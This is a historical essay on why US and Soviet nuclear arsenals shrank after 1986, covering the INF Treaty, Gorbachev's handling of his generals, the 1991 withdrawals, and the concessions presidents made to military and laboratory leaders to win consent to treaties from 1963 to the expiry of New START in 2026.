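For decades, arguments over how many weapons were enough had little effect on the totals. Then both arsenals shrank quickly. The Soviet total began to fall after 1986, and by 1992 the American stockpile was down to 13,708 warheads, less than half its peak. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet general secretary in March 1985, overruled his generals on several important decisions, but the generals themselves produced the most ambitious disarmament plan of the period. The common account, in which he overruled generals who wanted to keep their weapons, is therefore incomplete.

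### A disarmament plan from the General Staff

In the spring of 1985 Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, told Kornienko, the deputy foreign minister, that he and a few other officers were secretly drafting a program to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* reports that the draft was nearly ready by midsummer, but the officers waited for a moment when Soviet leaders were likely to accept it. They found one after Gorbachev met Ronald Reagan in Geneva that November. A general took the plan to Gorbachev, who was on vacation by the Black Sea, and Gorbachev announced it in January 1986.

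Under the plan, the superpowers would begin by halving their strategic weapons and removing medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would give up their tactical weapons. From 1995 they would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons, finishing by 2000.

The officers had mixed motives. The plan would have removed the Pershing II, the fast American missile in West Germany that frightened them most, and left the Soviet Union with the larger army in Europe. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert, recalled that Akhromeyev meant to make full use of this advantage if the Americans happened to accept. Andrei Grachev, later Gorbachev's spokesman, wrote that the drafters thought the chance of that was close to zero. He added that Gorbachev trapped the military into supporting deep cuts by adopting the General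 Staff's own plan.

But the officers had also lost faith in fighting a nuclear war. General Staff studies had shown that armies meant to advance 150 kilometers a day could not advance even 50 on a nuclear battlefield. Planners still had to write scenarios that ended in victory, because party doctrine required it. By the early 1980s Ogarkov and Akhromeyev were arguing that neither superpower could win a nuclear war and that a long conventional war had become more likely. Ogarkov used the argument to ask for more money for advanced conventional weapons, according to *Gorbachev and the Military*, the CIA's 1987 assessment. Gorbachev used it to justify smaller nuclear forces.

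Officers who could accept fewer nuclear weapons still insisted on equal terms. Most of their disputes with Gorbachev were about this.

### The INF Treaty

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Akhromeyev accepted the removal of medium-range missiles from Europe only if the Americans also agreed to cuts in strategic weapons and limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's program for missile defenses in space. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped these conditions. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued that a separate treaty on medium-range missiles was the only way to reach a strategic one while Reagan was in office. Many officers thought Gorbachev was giving in to Reagan, but at first none opposed him openly.

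The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. Soviet negotiators had traditionally insisted on equal numbers and had wanted to count British and French weapons on the Western side. Gorbachev gave up that demand without consulting the military, according to Boston Review. Many officers still supported the treaty because it removed the Pershing II.

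They objected most strongly to the loss of the SS-23, a new mobile missile. Savranskaya and Blanton put its tested range at 400 kilometers and Boston Review at 450, both below the treaty's limit. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, insisted that the treaty cover it. Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov and Akhromeyev were on record against this. On April 14, 1987, Gorbachev agreed to give up the missile at a meeting with Shultz in the Kremlin. Akhromeyev would normally have attended the whole meeting, but Gorbachev had him join only after the concession, when the talk turned to strategic weapons. The next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had been there throughout.

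Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev did not tell the Politburo about it until July. Officers who kept raising the matter faced threats of party discipline, and the military leadership gave in about a week before the signing. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 SS-23s.

The officers' case was weaker than it looked, because an October 1987 briefing paper for the committee that oversaw arms control put the range of a modified SS-23 at up to 600 kilometers and advised against telling the Americans. But Gorbachev and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had not been candid either. In this case they had kept Akhromeyev, their senior military adviser, uninformed. Shevardnadze later wrote that Akhromeyev had sat beside Gorbachev during the talks on these missiles, but the transcripts show that he had not.

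Inspection caused less trouble, although the Soviet Union had refused it for decades. In early 1986 Akhromeyev and a deputy defense minister, Vasily Shabanov, wrote that satellites and similar means were usually adequate for checking a treaty. Later that year the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection of conventional forces. In March 1987 it proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, more than the American government would accept. According to Boston Review, the military's resistance quickly collapsed once the leadership invoked military and party discipline.

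### The troop cuts of December 1988

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, a tenth of the total, and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. These were conventional forces, but the Soviet advantage in tanks was NATO's main reason for keeping thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in Europe.

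Ivan Tretyak, who commanded the air defense forces, had warned that February that Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts of the late 1950s were a "rash" step that "dealt a terrible blow at our defense capacity". *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman, 1989) describes other officers who saw that a huge surplus of tanks was losing its value against advanced Western weapons, but were reluctant to give it up while their budget was also under threat.

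Gorbachev planned the announcement with a handful of advisers. On November 3 he presented the idea to the Politburo, with the defense minister present. He complained that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did, mentioned only at the end that the cuts would be unilateral, and gave no figures. According to the National Security Archive (2018), his aide Anatoly Chernyaev advised him to present the cuts so as to co-opt the military, which had taken no part in the real decision.

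Akhromeyev resigned as chief of the General Staff on the day of Gorbachev's speech. The Deseret News (1988) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman attributed the resignation to poor health and said Akhromeyev supported the proposals. Gorbachev denied facing any military opposition, but almost all the American experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed* believed that he had won a bitter fight.

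Both versions may be partly true. Akhromeyev had tried to resign after Reykjavik, but Gorbachev persuaded him to stay by appealing to his patriotism and sense of duty. After leaving the General Staff he became Gorbachev's adviser. In July 1989 he told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that Soviet military spending could fall by a third to a half before 1995 if arms talks succeeded, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Marshal Tells U.S. of Fears Over 'Star Wars'* (1989) reported.

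### How Gorbachev controlled the military

Gorbachev had few ties to senior officers, and he used appointments to gain control over them. He kept Defense Minister Sokolov a nonvoting member of the Politburo, although the previous two defense ministers had been full members. In July 1985 he reportedly told commanders in Minsk that the party ran the army and that their budget would not grow before 1990. More than a third of the top command had changed by May 28, 1987, when Mathias Rust, a 19-year-old West German, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defenses and landed next to Red Square.

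Sokolov lost his post within days, and more than 150 other officers lost theirs. Gorbachev replaced him with Dmitry Yazov, the most junior of 14 deputy ministers, who had no background in arms control and depended entirely on Gorbachev's patronage. By the end of 1988 Gorbachev had replaced the leaders of the ministry and the General Staff, the Warsaw Pact's commander and the heads of all the military districts.

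Gorbachev also broke the General Staff's monopoly on expertise. Shevardnadze, an ally with no diplomatic experience, became foreign minister in July 1985, and his ministry opened its own arms control department. Starodubov moved from the General Staff to the party's Central Committee, where he could check the military's technical claims for the leadership. Scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev helped persuade Gorbachev that SDI was not technically feasible, which made it easier to sign a missile treaty that did not limit SDI. In July 1988 Shevardnadze claimed the right for his ministry to "verify" major military innovations, and the ministry's journal led a press campaign against the General Staff. For the first time Soviet leaders had something like McNamara's analysts, though with less access to the military's data.

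Gorbachev's main argument to the officers was economic. Without modern industry, he said, the country would fall behind the United States militarily as well. Some officers agreed, and because the country had invested heavily in arms factories during the previous decade, the military could still get most of the weapons it expected until about 1989. Akhromeyev worried that "better televisions and washing machines today will cause us to have poorer tanks tomorrow".

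By 1988 the budget deficit and shortages of consumer goods had made the argument more urgent. It was stronger for tanks and soldiers than for nuclear weapons, because strategic offensive forces took only about 10 percent of Soviet military spending. Gorbachev hoped mainly to avoid the cost of another round of the arms race.

### Obedience and the coup of August 1991

These methods depended on officers obeying orders they thought mistaken. The CIA's assessment was that they would obey. The Soviet high command had not reacted forcefully when Stalin executed most of its senior leaders in the 1930s, or when Khrushchev dismissed the war hero Marshal Georgy Zhukov in 1957. Under Gorbachev, officers complained and delayed. General Mikhail Moiseyev, Akhromeyev's successor, acknowledged that many had "dragged their feet" on the new defensive doctrine. But they still destroyed the missiles, let in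 American inspectors and began bringing the tank divisions home.

The CIA also thought that officers could threaten Gorbachev directly only with the help of the KGB and the party bodies that watched over them. They had that help in August 1991, when Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's chairman, led a group of senior officials who confined Gorbachev to his vacation house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. The group included Yazov, whom Gorbachev had promoted because he seemed dependable. Akhromeyev came back from vacation to offer his help. The coup collapsed after three days, partly because other commanders opposed it and troops did not storm the Russian parliament. Akhromeyev killed himself soon afterward.

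The National Security Archive attributes some of the officers' anger to the troop cuts, because the government never properly provided for those who lost their posts. But the plotters were mostly civilians, and they acted a day before several Soviet republics were due to sign a treaty that would have weakened the central government. Yazov and Akhromeyev had carried out reductions they disliked, and for six years their loyalty to the Soviet state had been hard to distinguish from loyalty to Gorbachev. They turned against him when they thought he was letting that state dissolve.

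The plotters also cut Gorbachev's communications, including the equipment he would have used to authorize a nuclear launch. Yazov and Moiseyev had the other two sets. Control of the remaining weapons, like the reductions, depended on the military's obedience.

### Reagan and the strategic treaty

Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years, although he ordered one of the largest military buildups of the Cold War. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, describe his 1979 visit to the command center in Colorado that would track a Soviet attack. The general in charge told him one SS-18 could destroy the center, and that an American city would get ten to fifteen minutes' warning. Reagan complained to an aide that after spending so much money, the country could do nothing to stop a missile.

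Few officials around Reagan shared his hopes of abolishing nuclear weapons. In 1981 he had proposed eliminating medium-range missiles on both sides, the idea that became the INF Treaty. The Pentagon regarded the proposal as a public relations gesture because it expected the Soviets to refuse. When Gorbachev's abolition plan arrived in January 1986, Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Shultz told skeptical arms control officials that the president "thinks it's a hell of a good idea". But the Pentagon and nearly all the allied governments opposed abolition, and Reagan's reply dealt only with medium-range missiles. At Reykjavik he and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not limit tests of SDI in space.

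Gorbachev hoped to sign a Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) before Reagan left office. The U.S. Navy opposed limits on its submarine-launched cruise missiles, and the Pentagon and the White House staff wanted to move slowly. President-elect George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev in December 1988 that he would need time to review the issues. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on July 31, 1991, less than three weeks before the coup. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under counting rules that credited many bombers with fewer weapons than they could carry.

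### Civilians review the war plan

While the diplomats negotiated, civilians in the Pentagon examined the American war plan in detail. Dick Cheney, Bush's secretary of defense, backed the review, which began in 1989 under Franklin Miller, an official in his policy office. Kaplan, who interviewed participants in the review, reports that General John Chain, then the commander of SAC, had told Congress he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets.

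Miller's staff found that the planners in Omaha had read their guidance very broadly. When instructed to destroy Soviet tank forces, for example, they also targeted the factory that built the tanks, the mill that supplied its steel and the mine that supplied the ore. They had assigned nearly 700 weapons to Moscow and its surroundings, and dozens to a single missile defense radar. By 1991 the review had cut the number of strategic weapons the plan required by about half, to a little under 6,000. That was so close to the START limit that the reviewers may have known which answer would be convenient, as McNamara's analysts probably did.

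General George Lee Butler, who took command of SAC in January 1991, supported the review and went through the target list himself. He later said that the plans he inherited covered more than 12,000 targets and would have hit some of them absurdly often. By the mid-1990s the list had shrunk to about a quarter of that length. Some targets would have been dropped even without the review, because the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and planners no longer had reason to aim at Poland or Hungary. Butler also recommended canceling new weapons, taking bombers off alert and abolishing his own command. A joint command for the Air Force's and Navy's strategic forces replaced SAC in June 1992.

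Unlike earlier civilian reviewers, Miller's staff had the authority to see how the planners interpreted their guidance, and it then found a commander who agreed with its conclusions.

### The withdrawals of September 1991

The August coup raised the question of who controlled thousands of short-range Soviet weapons in republics that might soon become independent. On September 27 Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took American bombers off alert, along with the Minuteman II missiles that were due to be retired under START.

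The president's decision had some support within the military. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled in his memoirs that he had proposed scrapping nuclear artillery before the coup and that Pentagon civilians had opposed him. The Army had little use for short-range weapons that would have exploded on German soil, especially once Germany had reunited and Soviet troops were leaving.

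Gorbachev answered on October 5. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines, remove tactical weapons from ships, and take 503 ICBMs off alert. He also offered to cut strategic warheads to 5,000, below the START limit. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed and extended the promises in January 1992. The withdrawals could begin within weeks because neither side had to negotiate or ratify anything, but this also meant that neither could inspect the other's withdrawals. Russia still has many more short-range weapons than the United States. The official American stockpile fell by 5,300 warheads in fiscal 1992, the largest drop in any year.

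### The closed plants

American factories had already stopped making warheads. In 1988 the government shut down the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium, because of safety problems. In June 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores, to investigate environmental crimes. The plant stopped making cores later that year. The Department of Energy planned to resume production, but in January 1992 Bush canceled the W88, the only warhead that still needed new cores.

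With the plants closed, the services could no longer replace the warheads they retired, so each retirement reduced the total. The closures were not meant to reduce the arsenal, but without them the services could have asked for new designs to fill some of the gaps.

### Why the numbers fell

Treaties explain less of the decline than their fame suggests. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) point out in *The INF Treaty of 1987* that the treaty removed only a very small part of the two arsenals. START I required deep cuts but took effect only in December 1994, after the American stockpile had fallen by almost half since 1990. The treaties set firm limits and provided for inspections, so each country could reduce its arsenal with less fear that the other was cheating.

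Economic trouble gave Soviet leaders a strong motive for the reductions, but Brezhnev's government had kept building missiles despite slow growth from the mid-1970s. The United States had no comparable crisis and still made large cuts. Boston Review gives far more weight to Gorbachev's beliefs about reform than to budget pressure, while Gelman stresses the deficit. They differ partly because Gelman is explaining the troop cuts, which saved more money than scrapping missiles did.

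Leaders mattered most before 1990. The Politburo supported arms control, but a more cautious general secretary could have insisted on equal cuts and might have waited years for them. Gorbachev's unequal concessions changed American views of the Soviet Union more than they changed the size of its arsenal. In 1990 the Soviet arsenal was still larger than the American one had ever been.

Most of the reductions followed the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 and the breakup of the Soviet Union two years later. These events removed thousands of targets and the reason for most short-range weapons, and they probably explain most of the speed and scale of the decline. Gorbachev had not intended the breakup, but his refusal to hold Eastern Europe by force was a major reason the Cold War ended when it did.

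## Concessions made to win consent to arms control, 1963–2026

George H. W. Bush could withdraw thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 without a vote in Congress. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block one when all hundred vote. Few senators can judge for themselves whether a nuclear limit is safe, so they ask the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the directors of the weapons laboratories. This gives those officials great influence over treaties that would restrict their own work.

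Presidents have often won consent to arms control with side payments, which are programs, budgets or promises that an organization receives in return. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for Congress, explains that once 66 senators support a treaty, the 67th can demand almost anything, up to the point where the others would rather lose the treaty than agree. Senators seldom change their votes because of debate over a treaty's merits, but they often do so through bargaining.

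### The 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them to continue underground. Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests, but Khrushchev refused to let in enough inspectors to check suspicious tremors.

The Joint Chiefs would have doomed the Limited Test Ban Treaty by testifying against it, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. In April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that American superiority required tests "in all environments". Kennedy discussed the problem with Taylor, their chairman, in a taped meeting on July 9. According to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange* (2007), he was willing to let individual chiefs describe the treaty's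 military disadvantages to Congress. But he feared that they would meet and jointly call it a threat while his envoy was still negotiating in Moscow.

The Chiefs gave their verdict on August 12, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They expected the treaty to leave the Soviet Union ahead in very powerful weapons, which they had never considered important. They hoped that it would deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Their most serious worry was a "euphoria in the West" that would weaken military effort. They supported ratification on condition that the government adopt four safeguards:

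- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" program of underground tests
- modern laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly
- better means of detecting Soviet tests and violations

Kennedy accepted the safeguards in a letter to the Senate's leaders. The letter helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

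The government kept the first promise in full. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) cites the Natural Resources Defense Council's totals of 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests. The council's yearly figures show that about 680 of the American tests and nearly 500 of the Soviet ones took place after 1963, when both countries tested underground. The United States averaged about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, nearly twice its rate from 1951 to 1958. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior atomic energy official, told senators that without these tests Poseidon and Minuteman III would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets.

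The treaty therefore reduced no arsenal and moved the testing competition underground, but it did a great deal for public health. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from earlier tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Staying ready to test in the atmosphere was expensive, and underground tests soon made it less useful. President Gerald Ford weakened this safeguard in 1976, and Congress barred any spending on it in 1993.

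### SALT I and the new strategic weapons

The May 1972 SALT I treaty on missile defenses needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and the administration also sought a majority in both houses for the accompanying freeze on launchers. Opposition from Defense Secretary Laird and the Joint Chiefs could have endangered both agreements.

In June Laird told Congress he could not support the agreements unless it also funded new strategic weapons, above all the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber. The Chiefs asked for assurances of good intelligence, modernization and vigorous research, much like the safeguards of 1963. The administration had already requested more than $900 million for Trident in the fiscal 1973 budget. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

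The Navy eventually received 18 Trident submarines, each with 24 missiles. Carter canceled the B-1 in 1977, but Reagan revived it and the Air Force bought 100. Laird also obtained money to start developing a long-range cruise missile, which became one of the main obstacles to the next agreement because the Pentagon did not want to give it up.

SALT I prevented a race in missile defenses and stopped the growth in launchers. It did not limit MIRVs, so both countries could keep adding warheads, and the new submarines gave the Navy more places to put them. It is less certain that the agreements caused the purchases. The Navy had been developing Trident under another name for several years, and Laird had sped up the program months before Nixon signed the agreements in Moscow. The promise probably helped secure Trident's funding and brought it forward, but the United States would very likely have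 built the submarine anyway.

### Stockpile stewardship and the test ban of 1996

The 1992 moratorium stopped the tests on which the laboratories had built their expertise. In 1993 Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve that expertise through computer simulation, inspection of old warheads and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. In 1995 Bill Clinton announced that he would support a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small, and attached six safeguards. The first was the stewardship program, which took the place of underground testing.

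The sixth gave the laboratories a formal part in deciding how long the treaty would last. Each year their directors would advise the secretaries of defense and energy on whether the stockpile was safe and reliable. If the secretaries could no longer certify an essential type of weapon, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing.

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. When it reached the Senate floor in October 1999, General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the Chiefs supported ratification "with the safeguards package". The laboratory directors were more cautious and said stewardship was promising but unfinished. The Senate added the safeguards to the resolution by unanimous consent. Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the treaty, said he had no problem with them. The next day the Senate rejected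 the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

Congress funded stewardship anyway, appropriating $68.9 billion from fiscal 1996 to 2008 by Medalia's count, slightly more than presidents had requested. The money bought several of the world's fastest computers, machines that X-ray imploding dummy warheads, and the world's largest laser, at Livermore.

The limit also held, though it has never become binding international law. Pifer (2024) writes in *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that North Korea is the only country to have tested since 1998. The arrangement looks less secure than it once did. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 Donald Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

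The ban makes new designs much harder to trust and shifted the laboratories' effort from explosions to simulation, but it does not limit how many weapons anyone owns.

The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, objected to the bargain in 1996. It calculated that the Energy Department's request for nuclear defense work, adjusted for inflation and excluding cleanup, was more than twice the 1975 level, although 1975 was a low point. It complained that the directors had "an enormous conflict of interest", since they both judged the warheads and ran the institutions that received the money. It cited a 1994 report by JASON, a panel of scientific advisers to the government, which recommended that plants copy old plutonium parts as exactly as possible without trying to improve them. A program that did only this would have needed fewer new machines.

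The directors have used their position less boldly than the group feared. They told Congress in 2008 that tight budgets were putting stewardship at risk, but they have never called for a nuclear test in their annual assessments.

### New START and the modernization money

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitri Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (Good Authority, *As New START expires, what’s next?*, 2026). The warhead limit was about 30 percent lower than in the previous treaty, from 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

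The chief Republican negotiator was Senator Jon Kyl, who wanted money for the weapons complex. In 2008 he and two other senators had urged President George W. Bush to "halt the decline" in the nuclear deterrent. Medalia noticed that the 1963 safeguards had covered only research and testing, not warhead factories, missiles or submarines, presumably because the country was then building them as fast as it could. By 2009 many of the factories were old, and he suggested that new safeguards could cover them too.

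In 2010 the Obama administration planned to spend about $80 billion over ten years on the nuclear laboratories and warhead plants, and in November it raised this to about $85 billion to win Senator Jon Kyl's vote for the New START treaty. It also promised more than $100 billion for submarines, missiles and bombers. The three laboratory directors welcomed the plan, and the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26, with Kyl voting against it.

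Congress soon provided less than the plan called for, and in 2012 the administration shelved a costly plutonium building at Los Alamos. Spending then recovered, and the annual warhead budget reached $8.8 billion in fiscal 2016, up from about $6.4 billion in fiscal 2010.

In return, the United States cut its deployed strategic warheads, as counted under New START, from 1,800 in 2011 to 1,350 in 2018. Russia was already under the treaty's limit in 2011, when it declared 1,537. The total reduction was modest, and almost all of it was American. The treaty did not cover stored warheads or short-range weapons, so Russia kept its large lead in short-range weapons. The treaty's greatest benefit may have been information, since each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

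Zupo argues that Livermore and the other laboratories led a bargain for "full rearmament" and that New START began rebuilding the Cold War arsenal in modern form. The laboratories clearly gained from the need to win over senators. But the current American stockpile is about an eighth of its 1967 peak, and the Navy had begun designing a replacement for its Trident submarines before Obama signed the treaty.

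| Agreement | What it limited | What the president promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Vigorous underground testing, strong laboratories | About 680 American and nearly 500 Soviet tests after 1963 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile defenses and launchers | Trident, the B-1 and other new weapons | 18 Trident submarines, 100 B-1s, more warheads on both sides |
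| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Stockpile stewardship | $68.9 billion by 2008, no American tests, no ratification |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads and launchers | About $185 billion over ten years | 450 fewer American warheads deployed |

### The price of limits or a profit from them

Critics of these bargains say that the military and the laboratories profited from agreements meant to restrain them. Defenders say that no limits would have been possible without side payments. They differ mainly on whether the spending would have happened without the agreements.

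The defenders' best case is the 1963 test ban treaty. Kennedy feared the Chiefs, and McNamara believed the United States would be at greater risk without the treaty. The safeguards also addressed a real danger, because the other side has less reason to cheat when a government stays ready to test. The Chiefs stated their conditions openly and supported the treaty once the president met those conditions, which was loyal conduct even though it protected their programs.

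The critics have a stronger case in the later agreements. Trident and the replacement submarines were under way before the treaties that supposedly prompted them, and stewardship funding continued after the Senate rejected the test ban. This suggests that presidents were often promising what the establishment would largely have obtained anyway, though the promises gave it a public commitment that later presidents and Congresses found awkward to drop. The critics cannot show that the limits caused the spending, and two of the treaties came when the weapons they affected were aging.

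Many opponents of the test ban thought that the establishment had received too little. In 2009 they pointed to retiring weapons designers, failing equipment at the plants and a shortage of intelligence analysts. Medalia attributes this disagreement partly to vague promises, which left no agreed way to tell whether the government had kept them. He adds that a fixed budget would not settle it, because the amount spent does not show what was achieved.

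Concessions also worked better on the Joint Chiefs than on senators. The Chiefs accepted the terms in 1963, 1972, 1999 and 2010. Helms accepted the safeguards and Kyl won more money, but both still voted no.

### After New START

New START was failing before it expired. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep observing them for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never answered it.

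New START expired on February 5, 2026. Trump wrote that day that he wanted experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026) reports that his press secretary knew of no temporary agreement to keep the limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) found some hope in reports that the two countries would keep talking, but said both seemed ready to deploy more weapons. Seven months later there was no replacement. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, complained that the administration had "failed to engage constructively" with either Russia or China (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

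| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile, 2026 | Main replacement programs |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | Yars and Sarmat land-based missiles, Borei submarines |
| United States | about 3,700 | Sentinel land-based missile, Columbia submarines, B-21 bomber |
| China | about 620 | New silo fields, mobile missiles, new submarines |

TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) reports that China is adding roughly 100 warheads a year and could have more than 1,000 by 2030. Growth has probably been slower lately, since the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its forces, so concessions made to win consent to such limits cannot explain its buildup.

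The American programs that Obama promised in 2010 have outlasted New START, and they cost far more than expected. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the Sentinel missile would cost about $141 billion, 81 percent more than its 2020 estimate. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. That figure includes the cost of operating existing forces, so it is not directly comparable with the 2010 plan.

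The United States could also add warheads without waiting for new missiles, because it has spare warheads in storage and many of its missiles carry fewer than they can hold. To comply with New START, the Navy had disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines. In July 2025, seven months before the treaty expired, Congress set aside $62 million to convert submarine tubes to carry additional missiles.

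Meanwhile, the offices that would negotiate and verify a new agreement have lost funding. The Federation of American Scientists reports cuts at the State Department, the nuclear agency's nonproliferation office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Better monitoring of the other side was one of the four safeguards the Joint Chiefs insisted on in 1963.

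## Explanations of the overbuilding, from the 1970s to the 2020s

Until the early 1970s, most critics of the buildup blamed action and reaction between the two countries. Political scientists then built a theory of government on the idea that organizations such as the military services have interests of their own. Presidents acted on the same idea when they promised the Joint Chiefs new weapons in return for their consent to a treaty.

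### Doubts about action and reaction

*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cites McNamara and York among the early proponents of the action-reaction view. In the usual American version, the United States led the arms race, the Soviet Union responded, and American restraint would have brought Soviet restraint.

Many who held this view assumed that American officials habitually exaggerated Soviet plans. Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND analyst who had warned about vulnerable bomber bases, tested this assumption by comparing 51 forecasts by the secretary of defense with what the Soviets later deployed (Wohlstetter 1974). Soviet deployments exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. The forecasts date from the McNamara years onward, so his result does not cover the earlier bomber and missile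 gaps, when exaggeration did speed up American programs.

Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, but still thought each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programs.

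Trachtenberg and colleagues, whose institute favors nuclear modernization, found virtually no evidence that other countries had matched American restraint since the late 1960s. This claim goes too far, since Gorbachev reciprocated Bush's 1991 withdrawal of short-range weapons within eight days. Trachtenberg and colleagues also accept that the two countries' programs affected each other, and they believe the United States was often responding to earlier Soviet moves, which is still an action-reaction explanation.

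### Bureaucratic politics

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, studied the Cuban missile crisis in *Essence of Decision* (1971). He objected to explaining what a state does as though one person had chosen it. He argued that policies also came from the routines of large organizations and from bargaining among officials whose views of a problem depended on the posts they held. Allison developed the bargaining model further in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), written with Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon under McNamara.

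In one example from Enthoven and Smith's account of those years, an attempt to analyze the Navy's anti-submarine forces ended in deadlock. The chief of naval operations kept the mix of forces he preferred and declared it "essentially correct".

Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter*, tested the theory statistically on the Navy because observers thought its aviators, submariners and surface officers fought especially hard for their own branches. He examined the budgets for fiscal 1956 to 1988 and found that aircraft did not receive a significantly larger share of the Navy's procurement money when an aviator was chief of naval operations. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, believed that as chief he had corrected his predecessors' bias toward aviation, but aircraft received 34.5 percent of the money under him and 35.5 percent under the previous three chiefs, a negligible difference.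 Rhodes concluded that ideas about naval warfare predicted the budgets better than the officers' interests did.

This seriously weakens the theory, but it concerns how one service divided its money, not whether the services together asked for too many nuclear weapons. Robert Art, an early critic of Allison, thought that organizations would probably get their way on matters vital to them when neither the president nor the leading members of Congress took much interest. Those conditions fit the technical assumptions in the war plans fairly well.

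### The archives of 1983

Rosenberg's article on the origins of overkill and Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, a history of the civilian strategists, both appeared in 1983 and drew on papers that the insiders of the 1970s had not been able to cite. These papers showed how officers had turned target lists into requests for weapons and strengthened the case that SAC had pursued its own interests.

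Rosenberg also found that presidents had left the planners free to do this. In a lecture in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), he said that from 1945 to 1974 the United States had no detailed national policy on using nuclear weapons. The first general policy, adopted in 1948, kept the decision to use the bomb for the president but let the military plan as it thought best.

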